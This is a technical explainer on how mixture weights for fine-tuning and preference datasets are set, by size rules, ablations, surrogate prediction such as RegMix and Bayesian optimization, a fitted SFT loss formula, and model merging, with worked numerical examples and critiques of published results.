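# Learned mixture weights for fine-tuning and preference datasets

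## What mixture weights are and how they are set by hand

A dataset's mixture weight is its share of a training run. Language models nearly always train on more than one dataset, so these weights have to be set. A general assistant, for example, trains on conversations, math problems, programs, safety examples and more. Most teams choose the weights by judgment and trial runs, but a growing number of methods learn them automatically.

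In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes afterwards, developers collect prompts with example responses and train the pretrained model to reproduce the responses. In the notation of *MIXTURE-OF-SKILLS* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024), the loss for a prompt x and a response y is −log p(y | x). The loss is larger when the model gives the example response a lower probability, and each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

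Preference training usually follows SFT. A preference dataset pairs each prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model to score responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

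Tülu 3, an open collection of SFT data from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about 930,000 examples from 19 datasets, according to *DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2026). These include WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) sorts the collection into six skills: general, knowledge recall, math, code, precise instruction following and safety. Math makes up around half of the tokens, but another team could have chosen a different share.

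### Sources, weights and units

A source is one dataset, or one named part of a collection, that receives a single weight. With K sources, the mixture is a list of numbers w = (w_1, …, w_K) in which every w_i is at least zero and all of them sum to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. It is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three, where each corner represents training on only one source. For the 19 datasets of Tülu 3, it has 18 dimensions. Because the weights sum to one, raising one weight always lowers another, so within a fixed budget nobody can test the effect of more math data without also reducing the data from some other source.

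The prior mixture is the set of proportions that the sources have before any reweighting. These proportions usually follow from the sources' sizes, but they can differ a good deal depending on whether size is measured in examples, words or tokens. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on four sources with 103,400 examples in total. Their general chat source supplied 9% of the examples but about 42% of the words, while a source of short language-processing tasks supplied 61% of the examples and 39% of the words. Li and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the six Tülu 3 skills equally in SFT of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 51.9 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, when each skill had the same number of tokens, and 42.7 when each had the same number of examples.

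### Two ways to apply a weight

A developer can apply a weight by drawing a source more often or by multiplying its loss. On average the two come to the same thing. Write g_i for the average gradient on source i, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each of the model's parameters, which determines the next training step. If the training program draws source i with probability w_i and then picks a random example from it, the expected gradient is

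Σ_i w_i g_i.

Suppose instead that it draws every source with the same probability 1/K and multiplies the loss on source i by K·w_i. Multiplying a loss multiplies its gradient by the same factor, so the expected gradient is Σ_i (1/K)(K·w_i) g_i, which is again Σ_i w_i g_i. Other drawing probabilities u_i give the same result, as long as the multiplier is w_i/u_i and every source with a positive weight has u_i > 0.

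In practice the two methods differ in noise. Each step uses a small batch, so its gradient scatters around the expected one. Suppose two sources have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their individual gradients have the same mean squared size. Drawing equally from both requires multipliers of 1.8 and 0.2, which makes the mean squared gradient (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64 times as large as when sampling by weight. The average gradient is the same, so the whole increase is noise. The two methods give exactly the same expected step only when the optimizer takes plain gradient steps. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the extra noise also changes the expected step.

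Equal drawing also wastes computation, since half of it in this example goes to a source with a tenth of the weight. Sampling has a different problem with small sources. If a run draws n examples and source i holds M_i examples, each of them is drawn n·w_i/M_i times on average. A high weight on a small dataset therefore means many repeats, and the model may memorize the responses. Loss weighting can avoid the repeats by drawing in proportion to size, but it then takes larger steps on the same few examples. Neither method adds new information.

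### Rules that use only dataset size

The simplest rule is proportional sampling, which keeps the prior mixture. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight. Both cost almost nothing, and Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the pretraining literature, still count them as strong baselines. Temperature sampling covers the ground between them. If q_i is the proportion of source i in the prior mixture, a temperature τ gives it the weight

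w_i = q_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j q_j^(1/τ).

If source A has 90,000 examples and source B has 10,000, q is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. At τ = 1 the weights equal q. At τ = 10 the two powers are 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.990 and 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.794, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.555 and 0.445. As τ goes to infinity, both powers approach 1, so each weight approaches 0.5. The table shows the effect on a run that draws 100,000 examples.

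| τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average uses of each A example | Average uses of each B example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.445 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.56 | 5.0 |

A temperature of 10 already makes the weights close to uniform. Developers of multilingual models, where each source is a language, have used lower temperatures in pretraining. Chen and colleagues list 1.43 for mBERT and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. A temperature of 3.33 would give A and B weights of about 0.66 and 0.34.

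Caps are another common rule. A developer can limit how many examples any dataset contributes, which stops large datasets from dominating. Wu and colleagues object that this leaves usable data unused. UniMax, a pretraining rule that Chen and colleagues describe, caps repetition instead. It samples as uniformly as it can without using any source more than N times. With N = 2, source B above could fill at most 20,000 of the 100,000 draws, and the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

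No setting of these rules wins everywhere, even within SFT. On the four sources of Wu and colleagues, a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 32.82 under proportional sampling, 34.17 at τ = 10 and 33.81 under uniform sampling, over one knowledge benchmark and one chat benchmark. Shin and colleagues found that uniform sampling did clearly worse than proportional sampling on Tülu 3. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 56.72 over ten benchmarks with uniform sampling and 61.55 with proportional sampling. Proportional sampling also did better on the older Tülu 2 collection. They attribute the loss to overusing small datasets and underusing large ones. However, when Li and colleagues gave the six Tülu 3 skills equal tokens, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters rose from 64.4 to 67.6 on their six-part evaluation. The two studies used different models and benchmarks.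 Their mixtures also differed, because weighting 19 datasets equally does not weight six skills equally, so equal weighting is only well defined once someone has decided what counts as one source.

### Choosing a mixture by ablation

Teams that publish their recipes usually go beyond size rules by running ablations, in which they change one part of the mixture, retrain, and compare scores. The Tülu 3 team first built a separate mixture for each skill and merged the best ones. It then added, removed or shrank datasets to improve the skills on which the resulting model lagged.

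In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a more standardized procedure for the Allen Institute's later family of open models. For SFT, they fixed a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. The table below shows some of their results for the version of the model that answers without a long reasoning trace. The average covers eight benchmarks, four of which are not shown.

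| SFT data | Instructions (IFEval) | Math (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 61.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 29.0 |
| + instruction following | 74.1 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| + math | 54.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 29.3 |
| + code | 57.3 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 28.7 |
| + safety | 56.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| + WildChat | 59.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 30.9 |

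Each of the four skill-specific additions with a matching column (instructions, math, code and chat) raises the score in that column, and most lower another score. Safety data has no matching benchmark among the eight, so its benefits can hardly show up in the average. A procedure that maximized this average would tend to drop safety data, but the team kept it. In parallel tests for the reasoning version of the model, Ettinger and colleagues found that nearly every dataset helped on at least one evaluation, and their final mix includes some of each.

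In these comparisons, adding 100,000 examples to a base mix of 100,000 doubles the training data and halves the base mix's share, so either change could explain a difference in score. Small differences are also hard to interpret. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated evaluations of finished models, the typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.88 on IFEval. Retraining the models would add more variation. An 8.6-point fall in code is probably real, but a 0.3-point rise in the average may well be noise.

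For DPO, the same team kept the total amount of data fixed because more preference data did not always help. Scores on two of the benchmarks they plotted stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. They began with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly from their sources, capping WildChat at 35%, and then tested combinations of 50,000 prompts from this base and 50,000 from a single domain. Adding code prompts made code scores worse. Ettinger and colleagues point out that DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, which need not match the domain of the prompt. This explains why code scores might fail to improve better than it explains why they fell. The team then wrote nine candidate mixtures by intuition, trained on each, and kept the one with the best results. The hand-made mixtures beat the near-uniform baseline. For the reasoning model, they carried over only the three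 best prompt distributions because each experiment required far more resources.

Nine candidates are few compared with a full grid. Li and colleagues ran such a grid for SFT on three sources, with weights in steps of one eighth and each weight between 0.125 and 0.75. This gives 21 mixtures, because the budget is divided into eight equal parts and the two boundaries between sources can fall in any two of the seven gaps between parts. They trained all 21 at three data budgets on four models, for 252 runs, and the best mixture changed as the budget grew. If weights of zero are allowed, the same step size gives 45 mixtures for three sources and 1,562,275 for the 19 datasets of Tülu 3.

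### The general problem

Size rules, ablations and grids are all partial attempts at one problem. Let L_i(θ) be the training loss on source i for a model with parameters θ, and let L_val be the objective, a loss on separate validation data. The task is to

choose w in the simplex to minimize L_val(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimizes Σ_i w_i L_i(θ).

This is a bilevel optimization problem, in which a minimization over the weights contains another over the model's parameters. It has no closed-form solution, and evaluating a single w exactly requires training a model. A real fine-tuning run stops after a few passes over the data, so θ(w) also depends on the starting model and the data budget, which the formula omits. Chen and colleagues treat most pretraining methods as approximations that simplify the inner problem, the outer one, or both.

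Automatic weighting of language-model data was developed in pretraining. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on the default mixture of the Pile, a text collection with 22 sources. They then trained a proxy model of the same size, raising the loss weights on the sources where its loss most exceeded the reference model's. The proxy run sampled the sources uniformly and applied the weights to their losses, while a model of 8 billion parameters used the averaged weights as sampling proportions. The share of one web source, Pile-CC, rose from 11% to 61%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a baseline trained on the default mixture, and it reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as the large run. However, a proxy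 with 1 billion parameters gave more weight to a different web source, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that several mixtures may be locally optimal. *DoGE* (2023) also used a small proxy model, but based the weights on an estimate of how training on each source generalizes. *RegMix* (2024) fitted a regression to many small runs.

Fine-tuning changes the problem because the model already has abilities, and its pretraining affects which ones it lacks. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that weights found on a small model will suit a larger one pretrained on different text. Fine-tuning data are also scarce. When their method increased the share of precise instruction-following data in Tülu 3, they had to repeat those examples several times, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's IFEval score fell from 65.3 to 51.2. They suspect overfitting, but the model predicted held-out text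 from that source slightly better than before, so memorization of the repeated examples cannot be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning also has more goals. A fine-tuned assistant has to follow instructions, write code, solve math problems and decline harmful requests, and no single validation loss covers all of these well. On Orca, a collection of older datasets that each contain many tasks, Li and colleagues found no correlation between validation loss and benchmark scores, and the mixture with the lowest loss did no better on the benchmarks than the others.

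## Predicting the best mixture from small training runs

Prediction methods use small training runs to estimate which mixture will work best, so the developer doesn't have to train the full model on every candidate. The developer first does many proxy runs, which use a small model or little data only to test how a mixture performs. The developer then uses the results to fit a surrogate, a function that predicts the objective from the mixture weights. A program can use the surrogate to compare a million mixtures in seconds, and the developer trains the full model on the most promising one.

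### The RegMix recipe

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, worked out a simple version of this approach for pretraining. They first draw random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the simplex. Its density at a mixture w is proportional to

Π_i w_i^(a_i − 1),

where the positive numbers a_i control both the average mixture and the spread around it. Liu and colleagues set a_i = c·q_i, where q_i is the share of source i in the available tokens and c ranges from 0.1 to 5. The average weight of source i is then q_i for every c, and its variance is q_i(1 − q_i)/(c + 1). For a source with a fifth of the tokens, the standard deviation of the weight is 38 percentage points at c = 0.1 and 16 points at c = 5. Low values of c therefore produce many mixtures in which one source dominates, and high values stay closer to the prior mixture. Because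 the average stays at the prior, a tiny source rarely receives a large weight that the full run could supply only by repeating its data many times.

The second step is to train a small model on each mixture and record the objective. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens each. The data came from the 17 sources of the Pile that were still available, and the objective was the validation loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's web source.

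Next, they fit a surrogate to the 512 pairs of mixture and loss. They try a linear regression and LightGBM, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Finally, they predict the loss for many new random mixtures and average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single mixture whose loss the surrogate underestimates.

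The form of the surrogate limits which mixtures it can recommend. A linear surrogate predicts a loss of b_0 + Σ_i b_i w_i, which is always lowest at a corner of the simplex, so minimizing it puts all the weight on one source. *Data Mixing Laws*, a pretraining method, also fits a function that predicts loss from the mixture proportions, commonly θ·exp(Σ_i b_i w_i) + b_0. When θ is positive, this function increases with the weighted sum, so the best point for a single validation loss is again a corner. It can recommend a mixture of sources only when the objective adds up several validation losses. A decision-tree surrogate can recommend one even for a single validation loss.

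RegMix assumes that mixtures keep the same order from best to worst as the model and data grow, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. They tested this on 64 new mixtures with 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 25 billion tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear surrogate. Adding runs also improved predictions more than lengthening them. A surrogate fitted to 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens predicted better than one fitted to 128 runs of 0.8 billion.

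The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks with the chosen mixture, 46.8 with DoReMi's weights and 45.1 with the Pile's hand-chosen weights. The search used about a tenth as much computation as DoReMi and roughly 2% as much as one of the larger training runs. However, a model trained on Pile-CC alone also averaged 46.8 without any search, so guessing that web text was the most useful source would have achieved most of the gain over the hand-chosen weights.

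### Choosing each run from the earlier ones

RegMix fixes all its mixtures in advance, so many runs go to mixtures that are clearly poor. Bayesian optimization picks them one at a time. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, applied it to both pretraining and SFT. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each mixture a predicted score and a standard deviation for that prediction. It assumes that similar mixtures have similar scores. The assumed correlation between two mixtures w and w′ is

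exp(−‖w − w′‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖w − w′‖ is the distance between them and σ is a length that the fitting procedure learns. The standard deviation is small near mixtures that someone has already tried and grows with distance from them.

To choose the next run, the method computes each candidate's expected improvement, E[max(0, y − y*)], where y is the candidate's uncertain score and y* is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 59.00. Candidate A has a predicted score of 59.05 and almost no uncertainty, so its expected improvement is 0.05. Candidate B has a predicted score of 58.95 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Its expected improvement is about 0.10, because a score well above 59 is quite possible and any score below 59 counts as zero improvement. The method therefore trains on B, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats. A second version also chooses the model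 size for each run. It divides the information the run should give about the best achievable score by the compute the run uses, which favors small models at first.

For the SFT experiments, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of 17 Tülu 3 sources, with 200,000 examples per run. They did 256 runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 128 with the 3-billion model and 76 with the 7-billion model. The 460 runs took 13,119 hours on A100 graphics processors, an average of about 29 hours each. The team published all the scores.

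The 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 59.19 with the mixture recommended by a search that used only runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.35 when the search used runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. The version of the search that also chooses model sizes found the best mixture after 5,652 minutes of training time, 2.2 times faster than the single-size version and 4.4 times faster than the baselines.

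These times come from replays, in which the program looked up scores from stored runs and could recommend only the few dozen mixtures that the team had already trained at the largest size. Finding the best of a few dozen mixtures is much easier than searching all possible mixtures of 17 sources. The comparison also used a linear surrogate for RegMix, although LightGBM had predicted better in the original experiments. The replays show that choosing runs in sequence can make many of them unnecessary, but the speed-up in a real search could be quite different.

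The stored runs also show a problem with optimizing an average. The 7-billion-parameter model with the best overall score was nearly the worst on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. A better search can't fix this, because the search did optimize the objective it was given.

### A loss formula for supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues designed their method specifically for SFT. They keep the full-size model and shrink the data, so that the proxy is a short run of the model they want to tune. Because short runs say little about long ones without some theory, they assume a formula for how the loss falls as data grow:

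L_i = C_i·(N_i + k_i·(N − N_i)^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i.

N_i is the amount of data from source i and N is the total. E_i is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, C_i scales the part that training can remove, and β_i determines how fast that part shrinks. This power law comes from earlier measurements of fine-tuning. The term with k_i and α_i represents transfer by converting the data from all other sources into an equivalent amount of data from source i, so it treats those sources as interchangeable.

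The procedure starts with a base run on n = 660,000 tokens from each source. Then, for one source at a time, Li and colleagues retrain with 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3 times n tokens from that source and leave the others at n. With K sources this takes 4K + 1 runs, or 13 for three sources. Each source has five measured losses, which they use to fit its five parameters. A constraint keeps the transfer term from exceeding the amount of other data, so a token from another source never counts for more than a token from the source itself.

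The last step is to choose the weights in the simplex that minimize Σ_i L_i for the intended data budget. When every α_i lies between 0 and 1, the objective is convex, so any local minimum a standard solver finds is also the global minimum.

For three sources, the 13 runs use 44.5n tokens, or about 29 million if each token counts once. This is more than the 20 million tokens in a final run, but much less than the 420 million in a grid of 21 full runs, one per mixture.

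#### A worked example

Li and colleagues report these fitted values for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Parameter | Instruction following | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.1562 | 0.7512 | 0.9820 |
| k | 0.1948 | 0.0401 | 0.1235 |
| α | 0.5288 | 0.4467 | 0.5235 |
| β | 0.0510 | 0.0430 | 0.0439 |
| E | 1.0967 | 1.4934 | 1.2679 |

Suppose first that there is no transfer and that N counts tokens. At the best mixture, one more token from any source must lower the total loss by the same amount, C_i·β_i·N_i^(−β_i − 1), because otherwise moving tokens between sources would lower it further. With a budget of 20 million tokens, this gives 8.13 million tokens of instruction following, 5.16 million of math and 6.71 million of code, or about 41%, 26% and 34%. Since every β_i is small, the amounts are nearly proportional to C_i·β_i, which is 0.059, 0.032 and 0.043 respectively. Instruction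 following gets the most because its data lower the fitted loss fastest.

The transfer term suggests that tokens are probably the wrong unit for N. In the base run, instruction following has 660,000 tokens of its own and 1,320,000 from the other two sources. If N counts tokens, the transfer term is 0.1948 × 1,320,000^0.5288, or about 336 tokens. Math and code would then add almost nothing, and the three sources would be practically independent. If N counts multiples of n, the term is 0.1948 × 2^0.5288 ≈ 0.28, or about 185,000 tokens.

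The base run belongs to all three fits, so it can show whether N should be measured in tokens or in multiples of n. The three curves give 1.68, 1.92 and 1.81 for that run when N is in tokens, but all three give about 2.24 when N is in multiples of n. This agreement is hard to explain unless multiples of n are the correct unit. With that unit, transfer adds 28% to the base run's effective data for instruction following, 18% for code and 5% for math.

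The agreement also suggests that each curve describes the total validation loss as one source grows, although the formula is supposed to describe the loss on source i alone. The model predicts math text much better than general instructions, so separate losses on the three sources would not all equal 2.24. Li and colleagues' written algorithm also records the loss on the whole validation set.

With the corrected unit and the transfer term included, the best mixture at 20 million tokens is 42% instruction following, 26% math and 32% code, nearly the same as before. The same calculation gives 41%, 27% and 32% at 5 million tokens, and 42%, 25% and 33% at 200 million. Li and colleagues stress that the optimal weights depend on the data budget, and describe their plotted weights as changing at first and then leveling off. The fitted values for this model imply that the weights have almost leveled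 off by 5 million tokens.

The minimum is also very flat. At 20 million tokens, equal weights raise the sum of the three fitted losses by only 0.002 above its minimum. Even the most lopsided mixture in the grid, with 75% math, raises it by less than 0.06. Small errors in the measured losses could therefore move the estimated optimum a long way, but training on that mixture instead of the true optimum would raise the loss only slightly.

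The five runs for each source also can't determine both parameters of the transfer term, k and α. The amount of other data is the same in all five, so k and α affect the fit only through the constant k·(2n)^α. Many pairs of k and α give the same constant and fit the measurements equally well, but they imply different growth in transfer at larger budgets, where the method uses the formula. Runs that change several sources at once would allow k and α to be estimated separately.

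Li and colleagues prove that, at the minimum, a source never gets zero weight if its next token would help more than a token from a source already in use. They conclude that no source will underperform. But the proof concerns the benefit of additional data, so a source can still get a small share if its results are poor and improve slowly.

### How the fitted weights performed

Li and colleagues compared their weights with the 21-mixture grid on four models and three budgets, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). Over the 12 cases, the fitted weights were on average 0.66% worse than the best grid mixture, and in two cases they beat every mixture in the grid. The average gap grew from 0.27% at 5 million tokens to 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million, although Li and colleagues write that it does not grow significantly with the budget.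 One would expect such an increase, because the formula was fitted to runs of about 2 million tokens and the largest budget is a hundred times that.

They then reweighted the six skills of Tülu 3. This table shows the average over six evaluations:

| Model | Original weights | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
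| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The fitted weights beat the original ones every time, but for the two larger models, an equal-token mixture did almost as well. Most of the available gain for those models seems to come from reducing the share of math. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fitted weights cut math from 58% of the tokens to 13% and raised safety from 5% to 25% and precise instruction following from 2% to 16%.

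The average for that model also depends heavily on HumanEval, where its score rose from 44.5 to 68.3 even though the share of code data fell from 13% to 10%. Without HumanEval, the model would average about 1.5 points lower with the fitted weights than with the original ones. With the original weights, it scored lower on HumanEval than the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at programming, so the low score may reflect the format of its answers more than its ability.

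The drop on IFEval that Li and colleagues attribute to repeated data also appears in the smaller Llama model, whose score fell from 54.5 to 48.2. Unlike the larger model's, its perplexity on held-out examples from the repeated source also rose, from 2.28 to 2.58, which fits the explanation. The loss formula cannot predict this problem because it counts a repeated token as a new one. With the new weight, the 70-billion-parameter model is trained on each precise instruction-following example more than seven times as often.

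Repetition alone does not determine the result. Weighting the skills equally by tokens requires the same repetition for every model, but it raised Qwen's IFEval score from 57.7 to 61.2 and lowered the larger Llama model's from 65.3 to 46.7. The models differ in pretraining, and Li and colleagues also used different learning rates for them.

Orca is the collection for which validation loss did not predict benchmark scores, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is again the clearest case. The fitted weights lowered its average perplexity from 1.668 to 1.643, the lowest of the four mixtures, but its average over three evaluations fell from 57.2 to 54.8, mostly because its safety score dropped by almost seven points. Even a surrogate that predicted validation loss perfectly would not have helped here. Li and colleagues point out that the validation text does not resemble the benchmarks. They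 recommend defining sources by skill, which makes it easier to collect validation data that match the intended use.

The last test was a medical chatbot trained on 10 million tokens from Alpaca-GPT4, a general instruction dataset, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The validation data were entirely medical, yet the method set the mixture at 67.7% general data. The resulting model answered 76.8% of the test questions correctly and had a perplexity of 5.42, compared with 76.4% and 5.48 for a model trained on the same amount of purely medical data. Differences this small could be noise, but it is surprising that replacing two thirds of the medical data did no visible harm.

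The printed formula cannot produce this recommendation from the medical loss alone. If X is the amount of general data, the effective amount of medical data is (N − X) + k·X^α, which is largest at X = (α·k)^(1/(1 − α)). Under the constraint on transfer, and with α between 0 and 1, this X is at most 37% of the general data in the base run, or about 243,000 tokens (2.4% of the budget). The published weights make sense if, as the base run also suggested, the program adds two curves, one for the medical loss as general data grow and one for the same loss as medical data grow. The recommendation may still be good, but it does not follow from the theory of transfer that motivates the method.

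### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

In pretraining, the evidence for small proxies is fairly good when the objective is a loss on web text. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended RegMix to mixtures that change during pretraining. Replacing its 1-million-parameter proxies with 120-million-parameter ones changed the final model's average benchmark score by at most 0.05 points. Small proxies may be less reliable for harder objectives. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny pretraining proxies become inaccurate when the goal includes math and code, because such models have not trained enough to show useful differences. If every proxy solves almost none of the problems, their scores cannot show which mixture is better.

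SFT requires a proxy that is already pretrained, so a developer cannot use a fresh model with 1 million parameters. The smallest proxies in the SFT studies here have 0.5 billion parameters. A mixture that fills the small model's gaps could also waste data on material the large model has already learned. Li and colleagues avoid this risk by running the target model itself, which takes a lot of compute when that model has 70 billion parameters.

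In Li and colleagues' grid experiments, models from the same family had similar patterns of good and bad mixtures, which they attribute to shared pretraining data. If that is right, a developer could compromise by fitting the formula on a small model and using the weights on a large one from the same family. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, so the 0.16-point difference they found between searching with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters supports this. They also estimated how strongly each source affects each benchmark. The estimates were largely similar for the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while more sources appeared to matter for the smallest model. The larger models were also less sensitive to the mixture, so there was less to gain from finding the best mixture.

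In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in SFT. They divided Tülu 3 into five sources and did 512 training runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each on 100,000 examples. They then trained the same model with each method's weights at larger budgets. The development average covers the benchmarks they used to choose mixtures, and the unseen average covers six others.

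| Mixture | Development, 100,000 examples | Unseen, 100,000 | Development, 400,000 | Unseen, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27.03 | 24.43 | 30.51 | 24.71 |
| Best of the 512 runs | 27.98 | 23.45 | 26.13 | 27.08 |
| RegMix | 27.28 | 26.24 | 26.82 | 26.07 |
| Weights from Li and colleagues | 29.17 | 26.08 | 32.63 | 25.84 |

The best of the 512 mixtures beat equal weights by about one point on the development benchmarks at the original budget. With four times the data, it was more than four points behind on those benchmarks but had the best average in the table on unseen ones. RegMix shows a similar split at the larger budget. Most of the deficit on the development benchmarks comes from precise instruction following and from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is the only safety benchmark in the development average. Whether these mixtures transferred to a larger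 budget therefore depends on which benchmarks are used. Tang and colleagues used one random seed for everything, so some of the differences may be noise.

For the last row, Tang and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues published for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These weights still beat equal weights on a Qwen model less than a hundredth of the size, on both sets of benchmarks and at both budgets. On the development benchmarks, however, the whole advantage at 400,000 examples comes from TruthfulQA. Good weights may be less specific to a model than Li and colleagues fear, or several rather different mixtures may do better than equal weights.

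Transfer to a larger model worked moderately well. Tang and colleagues fitted a RegMix-like surrogate directly to the benchmark averages of the small runs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 800,000 examples with the resulting weights averaged 61.30 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.02 for equal weights. Their full method, which also uses measured properties of the data, reached 62.28. All of these models belong to the same family. For pretraining, Chen and colleagues list poor transfer between models, data and validation sets among the main unsolved problems of data mixing.

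RegMix's low compute requirement does not carry over to SFT either. Measured by parameters times training examples, the 512 small runs of Tang and colleagues required about 4.6 times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to guide. With the same computation, a team could have trained four full-size candidates and compared them directly. The search is worthwhile only if the target is much larger or if many later models can reuse the runs. This is one reason to look for estimates that do not need a separate training run for every mixture.

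## Estimating candidate mixtures without training on each

Model merging replaces most training runs with arithmetic on a few trained models. The developer trains one model per source, averages the models' parameters in the proportions of a candidate mixture, and tests the merged model. Its score estimates how a model trained on that mixture would perform.

### How the substitution works

The search begins with K sources and a single model with parameters θ_0.

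1. Train K copies of the model, each on one source. These are the experts, with parameters θ_1, …, θ_K.
2. For a candidate mixture w, compute the merged parameters θ_M(w) = Σ_i w_i θ_i. Because the weights sum to one, this equals θ_0 + Σ_i w_i (θ_i − θ_0), so each expert contributes its change from the starting model in proportion to its weight.
3. Run the benchmarks on the merged model and record the score.
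4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other mixtures, then train the starting model on the mixture with the best score.

*Merge to Mix* (2025), an early version for fine-tuning, averaged models with equal weights to decide only which datasets to include. Models trained on its selections were often nearly as accurate as those trained on the best selections found by training on each candidate. Developers can also keep the merged model as the final product, as *OptiMer* (2026) does in continual pretraining, and model averaging is an alternative to reweighted DPO. The methods below use merged models only to choose a mixture.

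### Why it can work, and when it fails

A plain gradient step with learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters. While the parameters have moved only a little, the gradient on source i stays close to its starting value g_i, so T steps on source i alone change the parameters by about −ηT·g_i. T steps on the mixture with weights w_i change them by about −ηT·Σ_i w_i g_i, which is the weighted average of the experts' changes. Merging the experts with those weights therefore gives the same model, to first order, as training on the mixture.

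Only the parameters have to add up in this way. The merged model's score can vary with w in any pattern, so the search can select a mixture of sources even for a single benchmark.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, carry the expansion one order further. For two sources, the difference between the trained and merged parameters in their derivation simplifies to

−½(ηT)² · w_1 w_2 · (H_1 − H_2)(g_1 − g_2),

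where the Hessian H_i describes how the gradient on source i changes as the parameters move. Doubling the length of training quadruples this error. The error vanishes if the two sources have the same gradient or the same Hessian.

Long training makes merging a less accurate estimate of mixed training, even when the sources don't conflict. Suppose two sources affect separate parameters, and s units of training on one source move its parameter a fraction 1 − e^(−s) of the way to its best value. At s = 0.2, an equal merge of the two experts moves each parameter 9.1% of the way, and s units of training on an equal mixture move it 9.5%. At s = 2, the figures are 43% and 63%. Each expert's progress slows as its parameter nears the best value, and merging then halves the distance moved. The mixed run trains half as long on each source, but it leaves out only the slower second half of each expert's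 training.

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly one source's update changes another source's gradient. The effect was 12% to 41% as large as that of that source's own update, and they infer that the merging error is small. This does not follow from their formula, because in the example above the error at s = 2 is large even though the sources do not affect each other.

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable Multimodal Data Mixture Optimization*, give a different argument, for experts trained until they reach the minimum of their own loss. If each loss is a quadratic bowl around its expert, the best parameters for the mixture are

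(Σ_j w_j H_j)^(−1) Σ_i w_i H_i θ_i.

The best value equals the plain average of the experts if all the Hessians are equal. Otherwise, sources with sharper curvature have more influence on it. For example, with one parameter, experts at 0 and 1, curvatures of 4 and 1, and equal weights, the best value is 0.2, but merging gives 0.5. Berasi and colleagues checked that the loss is convex around two of their experts, which supports treating it as bowl-shaped but does not test whether the curvatures are equal.

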